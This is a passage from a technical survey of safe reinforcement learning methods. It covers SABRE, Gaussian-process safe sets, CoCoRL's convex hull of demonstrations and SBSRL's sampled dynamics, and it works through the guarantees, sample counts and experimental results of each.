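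No rule can allow more actions and keep the same guarantee. If an action is unsafe under even one model in the set, it may actually be unsafe, because neither the data nor the assumptions have ruled that model out. Allowing more actions requires either shrinking the set, with more data or a stronger assumption, or accepting some risk.

A plausible set usually contains infinitely many models. When the models are neural networks, a team can check an action against only a finite sample of them, which is a weaker test than checking every model. If the models have a simpler form, a single calculation can cover the whole set.

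### Asking where the models disagree

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* applies the rule to yes-or-no labels from a person. Each model is a classifier that marks every action in every state as safe or unsafe. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, keeps the version space, which is the set of all classifiers that fit every label so far. The agent may take an action in a state only if all of these classifiers mark it safe there, and it asks for a label only where they disagree.

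Suppose a robot considers only classifiers of the form "safe up to some speed", and a person has labelled 2 metres per second safe and 6 unsafe. Every cut-off between 2 and 6 fits these labels, so the robot may drive at up to 2 and has a reason to ask about the speeds in between. If the person then labels 4 safe, the robot may drive at up to 4. Asking about the midpoint each time would halve the gap, so ten times the precision would take three or four more questions.

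Numeric feedback would narrow the gap faster than labels of "safe" or "unsafe". If a safety score falls linearly with speed and the boundary is at a score of 0, readings of 4 at a speed of 1 and 3 at a speed of 2 place the boundary at a speed of 5. Two "safe" labels at those speeds would not show whether any higher speed is safe.

Between episodes, the agent can ask a person about any action in a state it has visited, including actions it didn't take. A cleaning robot that stops at the top of a staircase can later ask whether rolling forward would have been safe. A worst-case agent can therefore learn about actions it isn't allowed to take, if the person can judge them by looking.

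SABRE first explores, rewarding the agent for reaching states where the classifiers disagree and using only policies that every classifier accepts. The person then labels the disputed actions in those states. After several rounds, SABRE uses the labels to update the set of policies that every classifier accepts, and repeats the process with this larger set. One run of this process for each step of an episode is enough, because the first run resolves nearly all disagreements about the first action of any safe policy, the second run does the same for the second action, and so on. The agent then maximises the task reward using only policies in the final set.

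A simpler agent would pursue the task from the start, switching to a safe fallback and asking for a label whenever it reached a disputed state. The paper argues against this design because the agent does not deliberately try to settle disputes, and its behaviour may change with every episode. This makes it hard to bound the time or the number of labels it needs.

The agent misses little reward if safe policies rarely meet the disputes that remain at the end. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an episode has $H$ steps, and no safe policy has a probability above $U$ of meeting a disputed state. Then avoiding disputed actions lowers the expected total reward by at most $HU$, because the agent could copy the best safe policy until it met a dispute and follow the fallback from there. With 100 steps and $U=0.001$, the loss is at most 0.1.

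For a total loss of at most $\epsilon$, the number of labels grows no faster than

$$A\,H^2\,\log(1/\epsilon)\;d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{\text{VC}}$$

leaving out constants, the dependence on the confidence level and smaller logarithmic factors. $A$ is the number of actions, and $d_{\text{VC}}$ measures how flexible the classifiers are. $d_\theta$ measures how much the classifiers can still disagree once they are nearly accurate, and $d_\Pi$ is roughly the number of policies it takes to cover everything that safe policies can reach. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\epsilon$. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten but only doubles the bound on labels.

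Near-optimal reward is guaranteed only with high probability, but safety is certain if one of the candidate classifiers is exactly right, the labels contain no mistakes, and the agent has a fallback policy that is always safe. The cleaning robot can stand still, but a car on a motorway has no such simple fallback. Wachi and colleagues list the need for a known safe policy in every state among the limitations of earlier work.

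SABRE can fail without warning if no candidate classifier is right. Suppose the robot is on a ramp and rolls backwards at speeds below 1 metre per second. None of the "safe up to some speed" classifiers can represent this. Once the person has labelled 2 safe, all the remaining classifiers classify 0.5 as safe too, so the robot drives at 0.5 without ever asking about it. Similarly, if the person mistakenly labels 5.5 safe, every remaining classifier accepts all speeds below 5.5, and the robot has no further reason to ask about them. The safety guarantee depends on one of the candidates being right, which the paper calls a major limitation.

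The SABRE experiment is a small proof of concept with five steps per episode, four actions and 21 underlying states. The agent can take a route with high rewards, where it learns slowly about safety, or one with low rewards, where it learns quickly. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE took no unsafe actions. It earned negative rewards while exploring the second route and ended up close to the best possible return of 2.8. An ordinary PPO agent reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions along the way.

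SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels if only the actions it took count, or 280 if every available action counts. The agent received features describing the safety of each action, and the candidate classifiers were weighted sums of these features, so the software could check for disagreement by solving linear programs. A robot with a camera would first have to learn suitable features, and the experiment doesn't test whether the guarantee would still hold if those features contained errors.

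### Safe sets from Gaussian processes

When the agent can measure safety as a number, a Gaussian process can supply the plausible set. Methods of this kind use a safety score $g(s)$, where higher is safer, and require it to stay above a threshold $h$. At each state the Gaussian process gives a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The plausible set contains every function that stays within $k$ standard deviations of the mean in every state. All of these functions accept a state exactly when the bottom of the band does:

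$$\mu(s)-k\,\sigma(s)\;\ge\;h$$

With a threshold of 0.2 and a band of two standard deviations, a state with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a lower bound of 0.3 and passes. A state with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has a lower bound of 0.1 and fails, although its mean is twice the threshold. If nearby measurements reduce that standard deviation to 0.1 and leave the mean unchanged, the lower bound rises to 0.2 and the state passes.

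Nearby measurements help because a Gaussian process models similar states as having similar scores. Suppose every state starts with a mean of 0 and a deviation of 1, and the agent measures a score of exactly 0.8 in one state. If a neighbour's score has a modelled correlation of 0.99 with this one, the neighbour's mean becomes 0.79 and its deviation 0.14, for a lower bound of 0.51. With a correlation of 0.9, the mean is 0.72 and the deviation 0.44, for a lower bound of −0.15. The agent may enter the first neighbour but not the second. The designer's assumption about how quickly safety changes between states therefore determines how far one measurement lets the agent move. If the terrain changes more abruptly than the designer assumed, the true function may lie outside the band.

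A robot can get stuck in a state that scores as safe. For example, the floor of a crater may be flat, but a rover that drives down may be unable to climb out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) observes that standard exploration methods assume an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but most physical systems would break before they could do this. The paper therefore includes the ability to return in its definition of safety.

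Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine this requirement with the lower bound. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a set of states the designer knows are safe, which can be a single place where the rover can stay. It adds a state only if the state's score passes and the rover can reach it from the current set and return through safe states. The algorithm can also use a limit $L$ on how fast safety changes with distance to certify states it hasn't measured. If the lower bound in one place is 0.5 and safety changes by at most 0.1 per metre, safety is at least 0.2 everywhere within 3 metres.

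To choose where to measure next, SafeMDP finds the safe states where a very good reading would certify new states as safe. It picks the most uncertain of these, takes the shortest safe path there, measures, and updates the safe set. It stops when the uncertainty in all such states is below a chosen tolerance.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds, up to a tolerance, every state it can safely reach. The proof requires a finite number of states, known and deterministic dynamics, and known limits on how irregular the safety function is. The agent cannot explore safe areas that it can reach only by passing through unsafe states.

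The width of the band in the theorem is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t\,\log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $B$ bounds the irregularity of the safety function, $\gamma_t$ measures how much can be learned about it from $t$ measurements, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. After 100 measurements with $\delta=0.05$, the band would extend more than 360 standard deviations each way even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 2, which gives a band of about 1.4 standard deviations each way. If the Gaussian process were exactly right, a state that barely passed would still have an 8% chance of being unsafe. They explain that with this setting they aim for safety in each iteration rather than over all iterations together.

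The experiment used an elevation map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold corresponded to 25. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. When Turchetta and colleagues removed the requirement to be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. When they removed the safety threshold instead, it drove over the edge of a crater. They had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration on this map, and a rover on unfamiliar ground couldn't do that tuning by trial and error.

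#### Stopping early and computing faster

SafeMDP maps the safe area without considering reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds an unknown reward, modelled with its own Gaussian process. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set and then maximises reward inside it. For the second step it uses optimistic reward estimates, as DOPE+ does.

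Certifying every state wastes time if the best rewards are already within reach. SNO-MDP therefore also keeps an optimistic set of all states that might still be safe. It plans over this larger set, using the highest plausible rewards outside the certified area and the lowest plausible rewards inside it. If the resulting plan stays inside the certified area, further expansion can't increase the reward, so the agent stops expanding. For example, it stops if it can already collect at least 5 per step and no uncertified state could yield more than 4. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and eventually comes close to the best reward available in the area it can safely learn about. A more practical version weights uncertified states by their probability of being safe. It stops sooner but has no guarantee about reward. Stopping early doesn't affect safety in either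 version.

The experiments again set $\beta_t$ to 2. On random 20 by 20 grids, the agent could also observe the safety of neighbouring cells, so it could often inspect a cell before entering it.

Computation is another obstacle, because the time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance $\lambda$ of a state. The program keeps running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals for states within $\lambda$ of it, so the update time does not grow with the amount of data.

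CoLSafe-MDP uses a margin with two parts. The first comes from measurement noise and shrinks with more data. The second, $L\lambda$, is the most that safety can change over the averaging distance, and it does not shrink. With the settings from the method's test on a 400-cell grid, the margin is about 0.14 with ten measurements within range and about 0.10 with a hundred, but it cannot fall below 0.08. The proof no longer needs the bound on irregularity used in Gaussian-process theory, but the designer must still know $L$.

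Murali and colleagues compared the two methods on a Martian map of 40 by 40 cells, one sixth of them too steep:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for the exploration phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| States certified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |

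The last row can't be right, because it lists 1,979 states as certified safe and the map has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 are safe. The claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states therefore needs checking. Its speed advantage is more credible, because it follows from how the two estimators work. However, CoLSafe-MDP needs more measurements, since it expands its safe set more cautiously.

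SNO-MDP's violation occurred with a band of about two standard deviations, far narrower than theory typically requires. CoLSafe-MDP's lack of violations doesn't confirm its assumptions either. It used the same $L=0.08$ as on the artificial grid. With distance measured in cells, this value requires flat ground to be at least seven cells from any slope of 29 degrees, the threshold on this map. Murali and colleagues don't report whether the terrain meets that condition.

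### The convex hull of safe demonstrations

Demonstrations can define a plausible set without labels or safety readings. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider drivers who have different destinations and preferences but obey the same rules. Their method, CoCoRL, requires neither the drivers' reward functions nor a model of the dynamics. It assumes that every demonstrated policy is safe and that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to other cars. A policy's expected total cost is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals.

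A mixture of two safe policies is also safe. Suppose an agent flips a weighted coin before each run, follows policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise follows $\pi_2$. If neither policy's expected cost exceeds $d$, the mixture's cost is

$$\lambda J_c(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_c(\pi_2)\;\le\;\lambda d+(1-\lambda)d\;=\;d$$

Any other policy with the same feature totals has the same expected cost, so it is safe too. CoCoRL therefore accepts every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals, the shape a rubber band stretched around them would enclose.

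This is different from averaging the actions. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the average steering angle leads straight into it. A policy that steers at the average angle has a positive collision total, and both demonstrators have a total of zero, so the policy lies outside the hull. But if the features don't include collisions, the hull may still contain the policy.

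Suppose the two features are the expected seconds per trip spent speeding and spent too close to the car in front. Three demonstrators have values of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their convex hull is a triangle that contains (2, 2), the equal mixture of the second and third. If the true rules allow up to 4 seconds of each, a policy with values of (3, 3) is safe. CoCoRL still excludes it, because the demonstrations fit equally well with a rule that limits the two combined to 4 seconds, which (3, 3) would break.

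For any point outside the hull, a straight line can separate it from all the demonstrations. That line could be the true constraint, so at least one plausible cost model rejects the policy at that point. Under CoCoRL's assumptions, the worst-case rule therefore allows exactly the policies in the hull. A fourth demonstration at (4, 4) would extend the hull to the whole square and admit (3, 3).

Stronger assumptions would also enlarge the set of allowed policies. Without the demonstration at (0, 0), the hull is the line segment between (4, 0) and (0, 4). It excludes (1, 1), even though that policy involves less speeding and less tailgating than (2, 2), which is on the segment. A designer who is sure that reducing speeding or tailgating never increases danger could safely add (1, 1). CoCoRL doesn't assume this, and the assumption would be false for some features, such as speed on a motorway.

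The edges of the hull are ordinary linear constraints, so any CMDP solver can search inside it. The feature totals usually have to be estimated from a limited number of recorded runs, though, and estimation errors shift the hull's corners. Lindner and colleagues calculate how many runs per demonstrator are enough to keep any excess over the limit below a chosen $\epsilon$ with high probability. By their formula, two features, two true constraints, three demonstrators, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and $\epsilon=0.1$ call for nearly 4,800 runs from each demonstrator. A stricter version of the hull that allows for these errors would guarantee exact safety, but it takes more computation and can be overly conservative.

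Lindner and colleagues also prove that the agent's loss of reward falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate. This requires the demonstrators to be good at their own tasks, and those tasks to be as varied as the ones the agent will face. The number of corners to discover can be very large, on the order of 100,000 with ten constraints and ten features.

The CoCoRL paper compares the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to explain demonstrations with a reward function alone. In a CMDP, the best policy may have to randomise, for example by using a restricted route on only some trips. When there is only a reward to maximise, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, but in some CMDPs every non-random policy that fits the inferred reward breaks the limit.

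In tests on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe across 100 random seeds. They approached the best safe return with more demonstrations. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies. An idealised imitator, which picked the best of the demonstrated policies for each task, did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed. The agent's actions were random 20% of the time during the demonstrations but never in the final test. This change made the imitator's stored policies unsafe, while CoCoRL could look for a new policy whose totals under the new dynamics still fell inside the hull.

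In a harder test, a simulated four-way intersection with five random seeds, CoCoRL stayed safe and earned high returns once it had about 200 demonstrations. After learning only from left and right turns, it drove straight on safely, and it stayed safe when aggressive drivers replaced cautious ones. With small hulls, the optimiser sometimes found no acceptable policy and the car stood still before the intersection for a return of 0, so some of the safety in these results comes from not driving. Lindner and colleagues report that every policy they found inside the hull was truly safe. All the demonstrations came from software that obeyed the constraints.

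Human drivers don't always obey the constraints. If a fourth demonstrator in the two-feature example spends 8 seconds speeding, the hull stretches to (8, 0), and CoCoRL accepts a policy at (6, 0), which breaks the true limit of 4. More careful demonstrations can't correct this, because adding points never makes a hull smaller.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use demonstrations to prove that places are unsafe. They assume they know the dynamics and what each demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as path length. If a shorter path existed and a skilled demonstrator didn't take it, some part of it must be forbidden. Suppose the shorter path crosses cells 1, 2 and 3, and other safe demonstrations have crossed 1 and 3. Cell 2 must then be unsafe. If they have crossed only cell 1, at least one of 2 and 3 must be unsafe, but the method can't prove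 that either particular cell is. Chou and colleagues guarantee that every cell they identify as unsafe is unsafe, but a robot that avoided only those cells could still enter an unsafe one. The worst-case rule would keep it out of both 2 and 3 until a safe demonstration had crossed one of them.

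## Checking a policy against a finite set of sampled models

The worst-case rule needs the highest cost that any plausible model predicts. If only the cost function is unknown and the plausible set is a band around an estimate, the top of the band is the worst case for every policy. Unknown dynamics have no such top. Whether it is worse for a car to slide further after braking depends on where the obstacles are, so the worst model changes with the policy. For every policy it considers, the agent would have to check

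$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F} J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of plausible dynamics and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ if $f$ were true. Each $f$ specifies what follows every action in every state, so the search covers infinitely many functions, and a small change to $f$ can alter the whole rest of a run. This is usually intractable.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) draws a finite number of complete dynamics functions at random, simulates the plan under each one from start to finish, and requires it to be safe under all of them. The paper argues that the shortcut of assuming the worst at each step separately is too cautious, because the true dynamics don't change from step to step. If a road's grip is unknown, for example, a step-by-step worst case lets it switch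 between high and low at whichever moments do the most harm.

Requiring a policy to be safe under every model is stricter than requiring it to be safe on average. In the earlier table of three cost models, action A passed on average, although one model put its cost far over the limit. Averaging the predicted movements can be even worse than averaging the costs. If half the models predict that a car will skid left into a barrier and half predict that it will skid right into another, the average path runs between the barriers. The mean model then predicts no crash, even though every individual model predicts one.

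Domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many randomly varied simulators, doesn't by itself solve this. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues) describes it as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour.

### How SBSRL uses its samples

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, apply the same idea to CMDPs. Their method, SBSRL, samples dynamics models from a Gaussian process. In the theory, the designer supplies the cost function. Before episode $n$, SBSRL chooses the policy that solves

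$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\;\;\text{for } m=1,\dots,M,\quad\; J_{s_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\ge d_\sigma$$

where $\mu_n$ is the Gaussian process's mean prediction and $f_n^1,\dots,f_n^M$ are the sampled dynamics. $J_{s_n}$ is the total epistemic uncertainty the policy should encounter during an episode. SBSRL evaluates reward only under the mean model but cost under every sample.

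No sample will match the real dynamics exactly, so SBSRL lowers the limit by $\Delta_\zeta$. Suppose that one sample, $f_n^k$, is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics $f^*$ for every state and action. The proof shows that the policy's cost under these two functions differs by at most $\Delta_\zeta$, so

$$J_c(\pi,f^*)\;\le\;J_c(\pi,f_n^k)+\Delta_\zeta\;\le\;(d-\Delta_\zeta)+\Delta_\zeta\;=\;d$$

The agent doesn't need to know which sample is the close one, because the policy has to pass under all of them.

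The required tightening is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

for $d_x$ state variables, $T$ steps per episode, a largest cost per step of $C_{\max}$ and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The number of steps is squared because an error at any step can change the cost of all the later ones. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, keeping the tightening down to 1 requires a sample within 0.000005 of the truth everywhere. A designer can accept a larger $\zeta$ and draw fewer samples, but the limit then becomes stricter.

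SBSRL draws its samples once and corrects them as data come in. If the Gaussian process's band for some state and action runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and a sample predicts 0.9, SBSRL changes that prediction to 0.5. As long as the true value lies inside the band, this moves the prediction closer to the true value, so a sample that started close to the true model stays close.

The agent also needs a starting policy that stays below the limit by some margin under every dynamics function the designer initially considers possible, and $\Delta_\zeta$ must be smaller than that margin. All sampled models come from this initial set, so the starting policy always passes the check. The prior model can come from a simulator or recorded data, but the designer must also know a bound on its error.

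The constraint on $J_{s_n}$ makes the agent explore. ActSafe ignores the task reward during an initial exploration phase, while SBSRL pursues reward from the first episode but must choose policies that encounter enough uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the constraint has no effect. Eventually no safe policy meets the threshold $d_\sigma$, which means the agent has little left to learn from any policy it is allowed to run. SBSRL then drops the exploration constraint and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

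Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy during learning is safe and the final one comes within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable policy. A policy is reachable if a continuous path of safe policies, each with some safety margin, connects it to a starting policy. The agent may never find a better policy that lacks such a path. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by at least four.

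### How many samples are enough

The safety proof depends on having at least one close sample. If a single draw is close enough with probability $p$, then $M$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^M$. To keep this below $\delta$, the designer needs

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 298.1, so about 298 draws give 95% confidence that at least one is close to the truth.

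The difficult part is finding $p$. Prajapat and colleagues start with the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of the process's mean everywhere, written $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$. The true function isn't the mean, and moving the target from one to the other lowers the probability by a factor that depends on how large and irregular the difference is. In Vignola and colleagues' version, which draws from the prior, $B$ bounds that difference and

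$$p\;\ge\;e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}$$

The number of state variables appears in the exponent because a sample has to be close in all of them at once. If the guaranteed probability is 0.01 for one variable, it is $0.01^4$ for four, and the required number of draws rises from about 298 to about 300 million. A smaller $\zeta$ lowers the probability further.

The lemma of Prajapat and colleagues covers one fixed, unknown system, as long as it satisfies the bound on irregularity. The true dynamics need not be drawn from the Gaussian process. Scenario optimisation, an older sampling method, assumes that the real system and the samples come from the same distribution, and guarantees a low probability of violation for systems from that distribution. The lemma suits a designer with one particular robot, but the designer must assume that the robot satisfies the bound.

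SBSRL's experiments use far fewer samples than this, either 30 functions from a Gaussian process or an ensemble of five neural networks. If each draw were close with probability 0.01, 30 draws would include a close one 26% of the time, and five draws would include one 5% of the time. For five draws to include a close one with 95% confidence, each would need to be close with probability of about 0.45.

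Even that calculation doesn't apply to the neural networks, because they aren't independent draws with a known chance of being close to the truth. They learn from largely the same data and can all make the same mistake, in which case adding more networks won't help. Vignola and colleagues call the neural network version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems".

A small set may be enough in practice, because a policy that meets the cost limit under every sampled model is safe if just one of those models overestimates its cost, however inaccurate that model is otherwise. But optimising for reward can favour policies whose cost every sample underestimates.

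### From sampled dynamics to sampled costs

Much of this reasoning also works when the cost function is what the agent doesn't know. Prajapat and colleagues prove their lemma for an unknown function that returns a single number, as a cost function does, and the formula for the number of draws is the same whatever the draws represent. If the dynamics are known, the tightening is also much smaller. Suppose that a sampled cost function $\tilde c$ is within $\zeta$ of the true one, $c^*$, for every state and action. Then for any policy,

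$$\big|J_{\tilde c}(\pi)-J_{c^*}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big|\tilde c(s_t,a_t)-c^*(s_t,a_t)\big|\Big]\;\le\;T\zeta$$

For 100 steps and a tightening of 1, $\zeta$ can be 0.01, 2,000 times its value in the dynamics example. Sampling could also be less conservative than using the top of the band, since a plausible cost function will rarely be at the top everywhere.

If the dynamics and the cost are both unknown, each sample must pair a dynamics model with a cost model, and in at least one pair both models must be close to the true ones. If the draws are independent and each model is close with probability 0.01, drawing such a pair with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 samples. The tightening must cover the error in both the dynamics and the cost.

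Other parts of the argument would need a new proof if the cost is always 0 or 1. Gaussian processes with the usual kernels produce continuous functions, and a continuous function must be off by at least 0.5 somewhere near a jump from 0 to 1. A designer could instead model a smooth quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and count a violation when it falls below zero. But near that boundary a tiny error in the distance can change the cost from 0 to 1, so the proof would need to bound how often the policy gets that close.

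Human feedback also doesn't fit SBSRL's assumption that the agent gets a noisy reading of the unknown function at each step. A label on a whole run or a comparison between two runs isn't such a reading, so the band used to correct the samples would have to be derived again. The starting policy would have to be safe under every plausible cost model. Visiting an uncertain state shows the agent how its actions change the state, but the agent learns the cost there only if it observes a cost signal or someone provides a label.

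### SBSRL in simulation and on a race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In one, a pendulum had to swing upright, with its angular speed as the cost and a limit of 6. In the other, a cart had to swing up a pole, with the cart's distance from the centre as the cost and a limit of 1.5. The paper defines its constraint on an episode's total cost, but these limits seem to apply to each step. The pendulum's speeds at each step would add up to more than 6 in just one swing from bottom to top, unless each step lasted over half a second.

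SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode on both tasks and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the cost only under the mean dynamics violated it on both. On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration.

These experiments depart from the theory in several ways besides the number of samples. The optimiser used fixed penalties, which discourage violations but don't rule them out, and the researchers chose the exploration threshold by tuning. The theorems don't cover the main experiments because those drew a new random prediction at every step instead of keeping one function for the whole run.

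A separate comparison included the sampling scheme that the theory does cover, again with 30 samples. Neither that scheme nor the step-by-step scheme had any violations. Drawing new functions from the updated Gaussian process each episode led to small violations on the cart task, averaging 0.006 over the limit by one measure and 0.025 by another.

The neural-network version learns critics for both reward and cost, so it needs observed costs but not the cost function in advance. Its cost critic takes the dynamics model's index as an extra input and estimates cost separately for each of the five models. The policy has to satisfy the cost limit under all five.

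Vignola and colleagues tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres to a target. The controller ran at 60 Hz with delays in measurement and steering, so its 45-dimensional input included recent history. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit was 15, which allowed light contact. The car first collected 25,000 steps of driving data, about seven minutes, with a safe but mediocre policy. SBSRL trained on these data and then continued learning on the car for 75 episodes, with three seeds.

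SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that enforced the limit only on the average of the critics' estimates had higher costs during training. Both versions started from the same data and models, so the comparison is a fair test of checking each model separately. However, the paper plots averages over three seeds without listing the values, so the size of the safety margin is unclear.

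The simulated tests were larger, covering five tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The researchers trained five starting models per task and ran five seeds from each. They report that SBSRL stayed safe in all episodes and earned more reward than SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues. MBPO, which uses a similar ensemble without any caution about cost, exceeded the limit on some tasks. On a cart-and-pole task, five networks were enough to stay safe, and larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

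### Learning the constraint from violation signals

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that learned both the dynamics and the constraint. A simulated robot received only a signal of 1 when it entered a hazard or touched an object, and 0 otherwise. Four or five neural networks, each trained on 80% of the data, learned to predict the next state. A single classifier built from decision trees learned which states were violations. Because violations were rare, the classifier could have scored well by labelling everything safe. To prevent this, the researchers stored safe and unsafe examples separately and limited the ratio between them in training.

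At each step, the robot samples 500 sequences of eight actions and simulates each sequence under every dynamics model. It averages the predicted rewards but takes the highest predicted cost:

$$\hat r=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s_{t+1}^b),\qquad \hat c=\sum_t\beta^t\,\max_b\, c(s_{t+1}^b)$$

where $s_{t+1}^b$ is the state that model $b$ predicts, $B$ is the number of models, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are discount factors. The method discards sequences with a predicted violation, keeps up to 12 of the remaining ones with the highest reward, and samples new sequences around them. After at most eight rounds, the robot takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

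If every sequence has a predicted violation, the method keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. In this ranking, the cost discount of 0.4 makes a violation at the first step count about 600 times as much as one at the eighth, so the robot will avoid an immediate collision even if this leads to several later ones.

Taking the maximum over the dynamics models accounts for uncertainty about where the robot will end up, but not about whether that place is dangerous. All the models share one cost classifier, so if it wrongly marks a hazard as safe, a path through that hazard will look safe under every model. Guarding against that error would require using several cost classifiers and taking the maximum over them as well.

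Liu, Zhou and colleagues counted violations during the first 10,000 training steps on four navigation tasks and averaged the counts over three seeds. The two alternatives used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty for violations from the reward. One also sampled in rounds, while the other chose the best of 5,000 random sequences.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy method | Penalty, sampling in rounds | Penalty, random sequences |
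|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust method violated constraints in between 0.07% and 2.3% of steps, and its reward was slightly lower than the alternatives'. Some violations were unavoidable because the robot started with no information about the hazards and had to learn from its mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest doing this part of the training in a simulator or with historical data.

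The table mostly shows the benefit of discarding unsafe sequences instead of penalising them. With a penalty, an unsafe sequence can still rank among the best and shift the next round of samples towards the hazard. The paper doesn't compare using the highest predicted cost with using the average while keeping everything else the same, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-case check.

### Correcting an agent's actions with an ensemble

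An ensemble can also check the actions of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024), the agent proposes an action for a robot, and a planner looks for the nearest action that all five neural networks predict to be safe. For each network, the planner calculates a region that should contain the robot at each future step. All the regions must stay within known limits, and the final ones must lie in an area from which a backup controller can keep the robot safe. If the planner finds no such action, the robot follows its previous plan. The safety argument assumes that the networks' predictions capture the robot's real path, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

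On four simulated tasks, this method had significantly fewer violations overall than the alternatives. Adding a rough physics model whose parameters were off by 20% cut violations by about a factor of ten and eliminated them on the pendulum task. Larger ensembles also reduced violations, but a single inaccurate network could rule out good actions. The planner typically failed to find an acceptable plan in 0% to 2% of steps, but it failed in about 39% in the worst case, which involved a two-jointed arm. Checking five networks instead of one raised planning time on the pendulum task from 89 to 872 milliseconds. A robot controlled 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds per action.

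## Whether the uncertainty estimate covers the true cost

Gronauer and colleagues' planner keeps a robot safe only if the predictions of its five networks cover the robot's real path. Every cautious method relies on this kind of coverage, and the proofs usually assume it. For example, Wendl and colleagues' safety guarantee extends to learned costs only if the cost model's stated uncertainty already covers the true cost.

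Coverage can fail because there is too little data. Many of CSC's failures occurred early in training, before its critic had enough examples of danger. More data corrects this. An ensemble also often provides some warning, because networks with different random initializations tend to make different predictions where there is no data.

The models can also share an error. Bradley-Terry cost models tend to underestimate the mean cost when a few runs have very high costs, so five models trained on the same comparisons would probably all give estimates that are too low. More data of the same kind would bring the estimates closer together without correcting the error.

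A model that is accurate on its training data can still fail once the policy changes and reaches unfamiliar states. For example, a cost model fitted to slow driving may be useless at high speed.

Separately, optimisation tends to select policies that look safer than they are, as in the example of the twenty tested policies. This can happen even in familiar states.

### Five models and one missing hazard

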